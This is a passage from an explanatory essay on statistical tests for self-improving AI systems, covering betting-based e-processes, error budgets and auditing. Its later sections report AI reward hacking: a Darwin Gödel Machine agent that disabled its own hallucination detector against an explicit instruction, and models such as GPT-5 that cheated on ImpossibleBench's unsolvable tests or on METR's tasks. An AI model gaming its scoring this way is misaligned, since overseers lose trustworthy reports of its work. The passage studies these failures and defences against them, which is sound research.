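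Both papers propose giving out less information. Dwork and colleagues put a program between the analyst and the reserved data. The program reveals the score on those data, with random noise added, only when it differs noticeably from the score on the training data. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin.

A self-revising system can overfit as a person can, but faster. In one experiment in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), a greedy system used the same 20 questions to propose changes and to decide on them. Over five runs, its average gain reached 24.44 points on those questions but was smaller on 100 separate test questions. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe a similar result from earlier work. Unrestricted editing produced the highest score on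 the development tasks but almost no gain on different benchmarks, and it more than doubled the tokens used per task.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites studies in which years of reusing public benchmarks caused less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. But it notes that a self-improvement loop bases each new hypothesis on earlier results from the same data.

### Testing as a betting game

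Even with fresh tasks, a system that checks the result after every task and stops when the result looks good will raise its false positive rate. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that a researcher can inspect at any time without raising that rate, and the simplest way to build one is as a betting game.

The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and, before each discordant pair, stakes a fraction λ of it on a repair. A repair multiplies the money by 1 + λ and a break multiplies it by 1 − λ. If the candidate is useless, the two are equally likely and the average multiplier is

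½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1.

If the candidate is harmful, the average is below 1. Either way, the bettor cannot expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence that the candidate is better.

Ville's inequality quantifies that evidence. If the candidate is no better, the probability that the bettor's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is because the expected final amount is still at most 1 if the bettor stops on first reaching 1/α. If the bettor gets there with probability p, those cases contribute at least p × 1/α to the expectation, so p cannot exceed α. For an error rate of at most 5%, the bettor must turn 1 unit into 20.

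With a stake of 0.5, each repair multiplies the money by 1.5 and each break halves it. Eight straight repairs give 25.6, which is above the 20 needed for acceptance, while seven give 17.1. Case A, with 12 repairs and 4 breaks, ends with 1.5¹² × 0.5⁴, or 8.1. It passes the exact test with a p-value of 0.038 if the researcher fixed the sample in advance and looked once. It fails the betting test unless the money passed 20 earlier, as it would have if the first eight discordant pairs had all been repairs. If the money never passed 20, the system must be tested on more tasks, and three more repairs in a row would be enough for it to pass.

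These multipliers are the same as in the earlier example of Wald's sequential test, where the alternative was that 75% of discordant pairs are repairs. Choosing a stake is equivalent to choosing that alternative. If the true share of repairs is s, the money grows fastest with a stake of 2s − 1, which is 0.5 when s is 75%. With a stake of 0.5, the money tends to shrink if the true share is below about 63%. A candidate that makes 60 repairs for every 40 breaks would therefore probably never pass, even though it is a real improvement. To avoid this, the bettor can divide the initial money among several games with different stakes and add up the results. The total still has an expected value of at most 1 if the candidate is useless, so Ville's inequality still applies.

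### Greedy acceptance and the betting test compared

In *PACE*, published in June 2026, ZayxShawn tested this betting rule on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts. Another model proposed one edit per round, and the system accepted an edit only if the money reached 20. Every decision in a run used the same 40 validation tasks. An accepted edit counted as false if accuracy did not rise on an audit set of 120 tasks that played no part in the decisions.

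In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so one large improvement was available. Over five runs each on school mathematics problems, greedy acceptance adopted an average of 3.4 edits per run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.0 with the 3-billion-parameter model. The audit labelled 42% and 30% of these edits false, respectively. The betting test adopted only the real improvement. With the smaller model, final accuracy rose by 57 points under both rules. With the larger model, it rose by 74 points under the betting test and 54 under greedy acceptance, but the greedy runs varied so much that five were too few to establish a difference.

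The second experiment offered no large improvement, and the models' outputs were somewhat random, as in ordinary use. The table gives the average number of edits adopted per run, over three runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Greedy acceptance | Share of greedy edits labelled false | Fixed-size paired test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
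| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The greedy edits lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points but left the largest model's unchanged. The main problem for the larger models was therefore pointless edits. ZayxShawn found the same pattern on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions.

The experiments support using some statistical test, but they show little advantage for betting in particular, since an ordinary paired test of fixed size did almost as well. The betting test's practical benefit was that it could stop early, so it used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance.

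The percentages are also imprecise. For one model, the betting test adopted five edits and none was a false acceptance, but the true share of false acceptances could still be as high as 45%. The audit itself is noisy for small effects. If an edit changes the outcome on 12 of the 120 audit tasks, the standard error of its gain is 2.9 percentage points, so some of the edits labelled false acceptances may have been slight improvements.

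With only 40 validation tasks, the test can accept only large gains. If the system uses each task once, the money cannot reach 20 unless repairs outnumber new failures by at least eight, a gain of 20 points. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault that lowered the score by about 18 points, the betting test recovered 14 points on average. Greedy acceptance recovered all 18, although 17% of the edits it accepted were false.

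The guarantee covers each candidate separately, not the run as a whole. If a system tests 100 useless candidates with a 5% chance of error each, it may accept five. ZayxShawn tried correcting for the number of tests across the run but rejected the correction as too cautious. With the error rate set at 1%, the corrected rule missed the large planted improvement entirely.

### An error budget for the whole run

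Wu and colleagues instead limit the probability that a system ever accepts a candidate that is no better than its incumbent. They first published the Statistical Gödel Machine in October 2025 and have since revised it substantially. In the revised version, the system may use development data to propose and screen candidates by any method. It then freezes the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test, and reserves part of a total error budget before drawing new data to confirm the gain. A failed or interrupted attempt still uses up its share of the budget.

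The theorem requires two conditions. If the candidate in attempt k is no better than the incumbent, the test must accept it with probability at most αₖ, given everything that happened before the attempt. The levels αₖ must also add up to no more than the total budget δ. The chance of at least one false acceptance is then at most δ, because it is no greater than the sum of the chances of a false acceptance in each attempt, and that sum is at most α₁ + α₂ + …. The attempts do not have to be independent, so each candidate may depend on every earlier result.

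One suitable schedule for a budget of 5% is αₖ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n levels add up to 0.05[1 − 1/(n + 1)], which stays below 0.05 however many attempts the system makes. Later candidates need stronger evidence, as the table shows for candidates that break nothing.

| Attempt | Permitted error rate | Repairs needed, exact test | Repairs needed, betting with a stake of 0.5 |
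|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no shared budget | 0.05 | 5 | 8 |
| 1st | 0.025 | 6 | 10 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 12 | 19 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 18 | 31 |

The number of repairs needed grows slowly because each additional one halves the exact p-value. But a budget makes small gains much harder to confirm. Case A, with a p-value of 0.038, would fail even on the first attempt.

Such a schedule may eventually stop all progress. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected total number of acceptances is finite if a fixed limit applies to how strongly the data from one attempt can favour a candidate over a useless one. A system can avoid this by collecting more evidence in later attempts. Restarting the budget would also allow further acceptances but would void the original guarantee.

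Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied a similar problem in 2021 for software that makes medical predictions. They considered rules that approve an update if it is not much worse than the current version. Under such rules, each update may lose a little accuracy, and the losses add up, which they call bio-creep. Requiring a strict improvement prevents this, provided every comparison uses the same population of tasks and the same score.

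### What the budget prevented and what it cost

Wu and colleagues first tested their method on problems where they could calculate every candidate's true value. In one simulation, the system adjusted how finely a standard method of numerical integration divides an interval. Its score was the share of 36 integrals that it computed accurately enough. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. Every rule except outright rejection began by screening each candidate on eight pairs of results.

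| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Average final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Shared error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation prevented the false acceptances, but most of the potential gain came from simply trying changes. Screening alone achieved about 94% of the budget's improvement with about a ninth of the evaluations. The budget also had no advantage here over a separate 5% test for each candidate. When the integrals had to be more accurate, screening alone made no false acceptances and reached the same score as the other two rules that tested candidates.

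The shared budget did reduce errors in a second set of simulations, which mixed helpful, useless and harmful candidates. With the budget, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs had a false acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with separate tests. Nearly all of the prevented errors were acceptances of changes that had no effect, so preventing them did little for performance. The budget also caused the system to miss more real improvements. In the setting where the largest available gain was 0.10, each run offered about 18 helpful candidates. The system accepted an average of 1.3 of them with separate tests and 0.3 with the shared budget, and its total improvement was about four times as large with separate tests.

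Part of this loss came from a poor choice of stake. Wu and colleagues used 0.2, and at that stake the bettor's money tends to shrink very slightly when the gain is 0.10. In the tenth attempt, their test had a 4.6% chance of accepting a candidate with that gain. No test with the same error rate and limit of 512 observations could have had more than a 14.6% chance, so a better stake would have caught only some of the missed gains.

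The only confirmed learning run in the paper made two attempts. It trained an image classifier on 100 kinds of object, with three candidates per round, each using a different learning rate. In the first confirmation test, the chosen candidate made 3,941 repairs and 954 breaks on 25,000 randomly drawn images, and the system adopted it. The second candidate had scored 0.43 points higher than the incumbent on the development images, but it made 401 repairs and 405 breaks in its confirmation test, and the system kept the incumbent. On a separate audit set, the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two attempts are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes, and a separate 5% test for each attempt would have led to the same decisions.

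In the revision, Wu and colleagues also stop counting results on CIFAR-10 (an image test) and a simulated lunar lander as certified improvements, because the published bounds do not support that claim. On CIFAR-100, another image test, the earlier version gave a difference of 5.51 points, but thirty matched pairs of runs show a gain of 1.54.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds a larger system, SEA, on this method. SEA gives each successive change to the scaffold a smaller share of an error budget, and it lowers the estimated gain in case the change alters the tasks and data the agent will encounter. Sengupta does not prove that the combination is safe when the system generates its own proposals and data. The main experiments do not test this either, because Sengupta left the acceptance test out of the live runs to save time. In single runs on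 52 software issues, the complete system solved four more than a control when both used one base model, and five more when both used another. Even if the complete system also solved every issue the control solved, the exact one-sided p-values would be 0.06 and 0.03.

### Whether the tasks that shaped a candidate can also test it

ZayxShawn and Wu and colleagues disagree about reusing validation tasks. ZayxShawn argues that, in practice, testing each candidate at a fixed error rate keeps errors from compounding when tasks are reused, but offers no proof for the whole revision loop. Wu and colleagues require new observations after the system has frozen the candidate.

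In an extreme case, a system fails eight of its 40 validation tasks and writes the correct answers to those eight into its prompt. The candidate then makes eight repairs and no breaks, and the betting test accepts it, although it will do no better on new tasks. The guarantee from Ville's inequality does not apply here, because it assumes that a useless candidate is no more likely to make a repair than a break, given what came before, and a candidate built from the answers to these tasks violates that assumption.

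An intermediate approach reuses the evaluation set but limits the information the system receives from it. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* proposes REUSE, a method in which the system receives only the decision to accept or reject each candidate, without scores or failed examples from the set. Ten decisions then have at most 1,024 possible histories, which limits the number of ways the set can influence later proposals. The method divides the error budget among all the possible histories, and its guarantee covers the whole run. An equal division would make acceptance difficult. Over ten rounds, there are 1,023 points at which the system might test a candidate, so with a total budget of 5%, a candidate would need 15 straight repairs.

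Another option is to draw a new random sample from a fixed pool for each attempt, as Wu and colleagues did with their images. Once the system has frozen a candidate, the difference between candidate and incumbent on each item in the pool is a fixed number, even if the system has seen that item before. A new random draw with replacement therefore gives a valid estimate of the average difference over the pool. The sample must be drawn after the freeze, so an old one cannot be reused.

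Such a test certifies an improvement only on that pool. If the system has memorised the pool, its accuracy there really is higher, and the test will correctly confirm this. The distinction between accuracy on the pool and accuracy on other tasks matches the one between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. If outputs don't vary between runs and the system tests every item, greedy acceptance makes no mistakes about the pool, because it compares the two exact scores. It can still be wrong about tasks outside the pool, which are usually the ones a developer cares about.

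*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that carefully chosen acceptance thresholds improved single decisions on fresh evaluations, mainly by accepting fewer candidates, but did not improve complete runs on reused sets of tasks. One possible reason is that greedy acceptance partly limits itself. After a lucky win, the incumbent has an inflated score on the validation set, which the next candidate must beat. This protection is weaker if the new candidate inherits the same luck, as a small edit to the incumbent often would.

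A larger validation set helped in some of those experiments, though in one case it required 16 times as much evaluation. It made no detectable difference with GEPA, a program that improves prompts, because the smaller set left enough computing for ten times as much search. When computing is limited, it may therefore be better to try more candidates, even if the system judges each one less accurately.

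### Separate tests for failed and solved tasks

An overall score can hide damage to tasks that the incumbent already handles well. In September 2026, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, proposed a two-gate rule that measures failed and previously solved tasks separately. If Z is the incumbent's failure rate, then

gain = contribution from failed tasks + (1 − Z) × average change on solved tasks.

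This extends Reitich's identity to graded scores. In case A of the running example, Z is 40%, the repairs contribute 6 points, and accuracy on the solved tasks falls by 3.3 points. In case B, the repairs contribute 9 points, but accuracy on the solved tasks falls by 8.3 points.

The first gate requires a minimum contribution from the failed tasks, and the second sets a maximum average change, δ, on the solved ones. The minimum must cover the greatest loss the second gate permits, plus an allowance for estimation error. If δ is 5 points, Case B fails the second gate and Case A passes it. The permitted loss in Case A is 0.6 × 5, or 3 points over the whole set. Case A's repairs contribute 6 points, so it passes overall only if the allowance for error is below 3 points.

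Because an agent's outputs vary, Cai and colleagues define the two groups by the probability that the incumbent fails each task and compare expected scores. A chance success on retrying a failed task (regression to the mean) therefore does not by itself count as an improvement. If the error bounds are valid, the rule limits the probability of accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. This limit can also apply to a whole run if the error rates for all the steps add up to an acceptable total, by the same argument as in the Statistical Gödel Machine. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) takes a related approach to changes in an agent's stored state, estimating gain, failure and regression separately.

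The two-gate rule has a performance ceiling. As the incumbent improves, fewer failures remain to repair, until even a perfect candidate could not gain enough to cover the permitted loss. The rule can accept a candidate only if the incumbent's expected score is below

1 − (1 − Z)δ − estimation error.

If every task is scored only as right or wrong and δ is 5 points, the ceiling is about 95% accuracy with perfect measurement. An estimation error of 5 points lowers it to about 90%.

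The rule itself creates this ceiling, because it subtracts the largest permitted change on solved tasks for every candidate, even one that breaks nothing. It also counts improvements on those tasks towards the limit, because it measures the size of a change and ignores its direction. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule that subtracts only that candidate's measured losses, plus an allowance for error. A candidate that gains 1.5 points and breaks nothing can then replace an incumbent at 97%, if the measurements are precise enough.

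That precision requires a lot of testing. If u is the gap between the incumbent's score and a perfect one, the numbers of tasks and repeated runs that suffice in their example grow roughly as 1/u², so moving from 90% to 99% accuracy would increase each about a hundredfold. They also prove that, in the worst case, the amount of evaluation any reliable test requires must grow at least in proportion to 1/u.

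To illustrate how a loop can stall, the researchers generated 288 changes to an agent that solves data-science programming problems. Using 48 tasks in each of four settings, the validation rule accepted two. The researchers reran the candidates on separate audit tasks and found that about a third met the target for contribution and retention. Not all of these were missed improvements, because the target permitted an average change of up to 50 points on solved tasks, which could outweigh the required 5-point contribution from failed ones. But further runs of one rejected candidate supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks. It had failed validation because its estimated contribution of 14.6 points had a lower bound of 3.8, below the required 5.

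### Weighing false acceptances against missed gains

A low false-acceptance rate alone doesn't make a rule useful, since a rule that rejects every change has a rate of zero. How strict a rule should be depends on how many of the proposed changes help. Suppose a system tests 100 candidates, each on 200 fresh tasks with 20 discordant pairs. Helpful candidates add 3 points, harmful ones remove 3, and the effects add up. The exact test at 5% requires at least 15 of the 20 discordant pairs to be repairs.

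| | 10 help, 60 do nothing, 30 harm | 1 helps, 60 do nothing, 39 harm |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: useless candidates accepted | 25 | 25 |
| Greedy: expected net gain (points) | +21.6 | −3.6 |
| Exact test: useless candidates accepted | 1 | 1 |
| Exact test: expected net gain (points) | +7.3 | +0.7 |

Greedy acceptance gains three times as much as the exact test when the proposer is good, despite accepting 25 useless changes, but leaves the system worse than it began when the proposer is poor. This difference may help explain why ZayxShawn's smallest model lost accuracy under greedy acceptance, when few good edits were available, and why removing the promotion match seems to have helped self-play programs for Go.

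The harm a useless change can do also matters. Rewording a prompt may be harmless, but adding code may make the system slower or harder to check, and a validation set may not measure either effect. A developer who can easily reverse a change can use a looser acceptance rule than one whose system will train on its own later output.

None of the experiments with language models is large enough to check a guarantee for a whole run. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs contain a false acceptance, a researcher would need 59 runs without one. ZayxShawn's experiments had three or five runs per setting, and Wu and colleagues simulated thousands of runs, but without a language model. An audit set can at least show whether a particular run improved the system. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* recommends reporting the score on such a set, with its standard error,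 beside the score used for selection. It estimates that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred tasks, several times the number on which most of these loops based their decisions.

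## When the system can influence its own scoring

Every test described so far assumes that the referee produced the scores by the declared rule. An agent that can run commands and edit files may be able to change its score without doing the task. A judge's scores can also rise unintentionally, as in the essay experiments, but a system that has access to its own scoring can cause much larger errors. An acceptance rule will tend to select the candidates that cause these errors.

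### Significant results from false scores

If the system in the running example corrects none of its 80 wrong answers but gets the referee to record 20 of them as right, the four-cell table shows 20 repairs and no breaks. The exact p-value is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, and the betting test turns 1 unit into more than 3,300. The candidate's true gain is zero, but it would pass even on the hundredth attempt under the shared error budget described earlier.

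This is an extreme case of a referee whose specificity falls after revision, here from 100% to 75%, so testing on more tasks would not correct the false gain of 10 points. Wu and colleagues therefore state that their guarantees hold only if the evaluator applies the declared rule correctly.

A false score also blocks later progress. The new incumbent has 140 recorded successes, but 20 are false, so it actually solves 120 tasks. An accurately scored candidate that solves 128 tasks, eight more than the incumbent, would appear to be 12 tasks worse, and the system would reject it.

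### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies its test logs and adds a feature to its own code, producing a new agent that the system tests on programming problems. The archive keeps every new agent that can still edit code, including those that score lower than their parents, because later rounds may build on them. The underlying language models do not change.

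After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The smaller set overstated the gain by 7.5 points. Selection could easily explain the difference, since a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of more than 6 points.

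The best evidence that the agents really improved comes from tests that played no part in selecting them. The agent selected on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent selected on Polyglot. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weaker, with a rise from 20.0% to 24.5%. The SWE-bench agent also kept its advantage over the first agent when the researchers changed the underlying model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% and the first agent scored 19.0%.

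In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the system look for a way to correct a fault in its underlying model, which sometimes falsely claimed to have run a tool and made up the result. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, using a detection program hidden from the agent. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but the researchers found from its code that it had disabled the detection and left the fault in place, against an explicit instruction.

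Choosing by score alone would have ranked the false solution first, and a retest would probably have given it the same perfect score. The agent could get that score without editing the detection program, because the program relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. Zhang and colleagues report that such false solutions were more frequent when they did not hide the detection program, but they give no rates.

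### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Honest and dishonest passes are often hard to tell apart, so in *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built tasks that can't be passed honestly. They changed the tests for existing programming problems to contradict the written specification, then told the models to follow the specification. A correct program must fail these tests, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. One test requires a wrong result in the "one-off" version, while the tests in the "conflicting" version require two incompatible results.

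The researchers removed any altered SWE-bench task that the original solution or an unchanged program could pass, which left 349 tasks. They also altered 103 LiveCodeBench problems but could not check them this way because those problems have no standard solutions.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The rates also depended heavily on the test conditions.

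| Change in conditions | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Option to stop and report a faulty task | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and report a faulty task | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
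| Several submissions with feedback, instead of one | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The stricter instructions made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original LiveCodeBench problems, so a developer looking only at ordinary scores would not notice that one prompt led to far more cheating than another. The last row matters for self-revision because a revision loop is a series of submissions with feedback. The extra submissions also raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, so part of a loop's apparent gain may be real and part may come from cheating.

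The 54% cheating rate on impossible tasks can't be applied to passes on ordinary tasks, which can be solved honestly. But models sometimes cheat on ordinary tasks too. Zhong and colleagues used model judges to look for cheating among passes on the original benchmarks, read some of the flagged cases, and confirmed cheating in most of them.

### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's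 *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of the first interval is eight times its lower end. The scoring rule therefore affects the estimate more than the sampling error that interval covers. At 11.3 hours the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and at 270 hours it would be far ahead of every model METR had measured.

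Discarding the cheating runs changes which tasks the estimate describes. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, with 10 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 60 cheating runs. The success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Discarding the cheating runs gives 10/40, or 25%, but this is the success rate only for attempts where the model did not cheat. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, most of the discarded runs would have failed without cheating, so 25% is too high. In METR's data, discarding cheating runs left no results for several of the long tasks that contribute most to the estimate.

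Each treatment amounts to an assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. If a is the share of honest successes, c the share of cheating runs and q the probability that a cheating run would otherwise have succeeded honestly, then

honest success rate = a + qc.

Counting cheating runs as failures sets q to 0, counting them as successes sets it to 1, and discarding them sets it to a/(1 − c), the success rate of the other runs. The true value of q can't be determined from the data. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail, which would make q low. But they also found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier, which suggests that some cheating runs could have succeeded honestly. A researcher who wants to know how often a model completes tasks within the rules doesn't need q, because cheating is a failure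 by definition.

In a paired comparison, how cheating runs are handled can even change the direction of the result. Suppose the revisions in case A include 12 cheating runs, six on tasks the draft had failed and six on tasks it had solved.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Repairs | Breaks | Tasks | Gain (points) | Exact one-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 12 | 4 | 200 | +4.0 | 0.04 |
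| Discard the pair | 6 | 4 | 188 | +1.1 | 0.38 |
| Count as failures | 6 | 10 | 200 | −2.0 | 0.89 |

Discarding the pairs leaves out six tasks that the draft solved honestly and the revision did not. A developer who chose how to count cheating after seeing this table could report a significant improvement or a small loss. Before the first run, the researcher should therefore define cheating, say who will look for it and decide how to count it. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, but METR also reported the other two estimates.

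METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones.

### Keeping the referee out of reach

The basic safeguard is an evaluator that the system cannot edit. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) protect the scoring program, the checks on outcomes and the records that determine the result. A candidate may revise its own internal critics, since these do not decide whether the system adopts that candidate. The second Darwin Gödel Machine experiment shows why the records need protection too.

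Making the tests read-only does not prevent all cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, it worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also cheated in ways that left the tests intact, which read-only access did not prevent.

A fixed evaluator can become outdated or contain mistakes. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to it, because evidence collected under the old rule does not justify a new one. Someone outside the loop should make the correction and then rescore both the incumbent and the candidate. A developer can still let the system revise its procedures for self-improvement while its scoring stays fixed. *HyperAgents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that such procedures limit how fast a system can improve when they are fixed and handcrafted.

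Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks, because a programmer can learn legitimately from tests. A developer could show the system some tests and keep others hidden to judge whether it has improved. But Wei and colleagues warn that reusing a set of tasks still causes problems when the set is hidden.

### Auditing what the loop selected

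A second referee that never influences selection can reveal problems that the first one misses. The developer scores the first version and each later incumbent with both referees and reports the difference between the two gains:

gap after k rounds = rise in the selecting referee's score − rise in the auditing referee's score.

Suppose each referee uses its own 200 tasks and gives these scores.

| Round | Selecting referee | Auditing referee | Gap (points) |
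|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 5 | 66% | 64% | 2 |
| 10 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| 15 | 78% | 64% | 14 |

With a variance of 0.14 per task, as in the earlier example, the standard error is 2.6 points for each gain and about 3.7 points for the gap between them. Chance could explain a gap of 5 points, but not plausibly one of 14. The system probably stopped making real progress by about the tenth round, while the score used for selection kept rising.

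A large gap can come from lucky selection, overfitting to the selecting referee's tasks, or influence over that referee. To separate these causes, the developer can run the selecting referee on new tasks. Gains from luck and overfitting to the old tasks will mostly disappear, but a system that has learned to influence the referee will keep its high score. A remaining gap may also mean that the two referees reward different things, so someone still has to read the outputs.

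The gap cannot reveal a weakness that both referees share. If the developer uses the audit scores to choose which round to keep, they then need a new audit.

People can also read a random sample of runs. If a share c of runs involves cheating, a sample of n runs contains no cheating with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. When 2% of runs involve cheating, a reader who recognises every case will still find none 36% of the time in a sample of 50, and about 5% of the time in a sample of 150. If the reader recognises only half the cases, the sample needs about 300 runs for the same 5% risk.

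Auditors should sample unchanged successes as well as repairs. In the example with 12 cheating runs, an auditor who read only the repairs would find six, because the other six appear in the table as tasks that both versions solved.

Model judges can read many more runs than people can, but they miss a lot of cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Some runs escaped detection because the model gave a plausible technical reason for what it did. The detected cheating rate is therefore usually lower than the true rate, and even a rule that counts cheating as failure will leave some false successes in the score.

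### When developers rate their own progress

AI companies now publish figures on how much their own models contribute to building the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The companies that can see this evidence therefore have a stake in what it shows.

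In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. Its scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 ("leads"), the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

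According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026, in Chinese), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

Claude is therefore the subject of the measurement, the investigator and the referee. The separate rater may share the investigator's biases, and it will repeat any mistake in the investigator's account. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which makes it harder for Anthropic to choose definitions that flatter the result. But Anthropic's models still decide which level each task has reached.

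Rating errors alone are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% if the same rater judged both months on similar evidence. The August figure of 26% is less certain. If a quarter of the work rated AL4 belonged at AL3, the figure would be about 20%. Work rated AL3 makes up roughly 64% of the total, so if a tenth of it belonged at AL4, the figure would be about 32%. The index measures who does the work, so a higher figure does not show that the work or the resulting models are better.

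An outside check could be small. If independent experts rated a random sample of 200 tasks and estimated a 26% share, the standard error would be about 3 points. The corrections for judge error described earlier could combine their ratings with Claude's. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index with their own data and third-party validation. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its staff.

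The same question applies to Anthropic's figures on monitoring. Its automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions it analysed in August. That rate could mean that dangerous actions are rare or that the monitor misses many of them. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. To estimate how much both systems miss, people would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts that neither flagged.

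Outside review has already found weaknesses in a company's evidence about itself. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research and development section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its main objections was to a survey about the use of Anthropic's model. METR cited the sample size, the questions' level of detail and framing, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

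Outside referees may also depend on the developer. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It therefore advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
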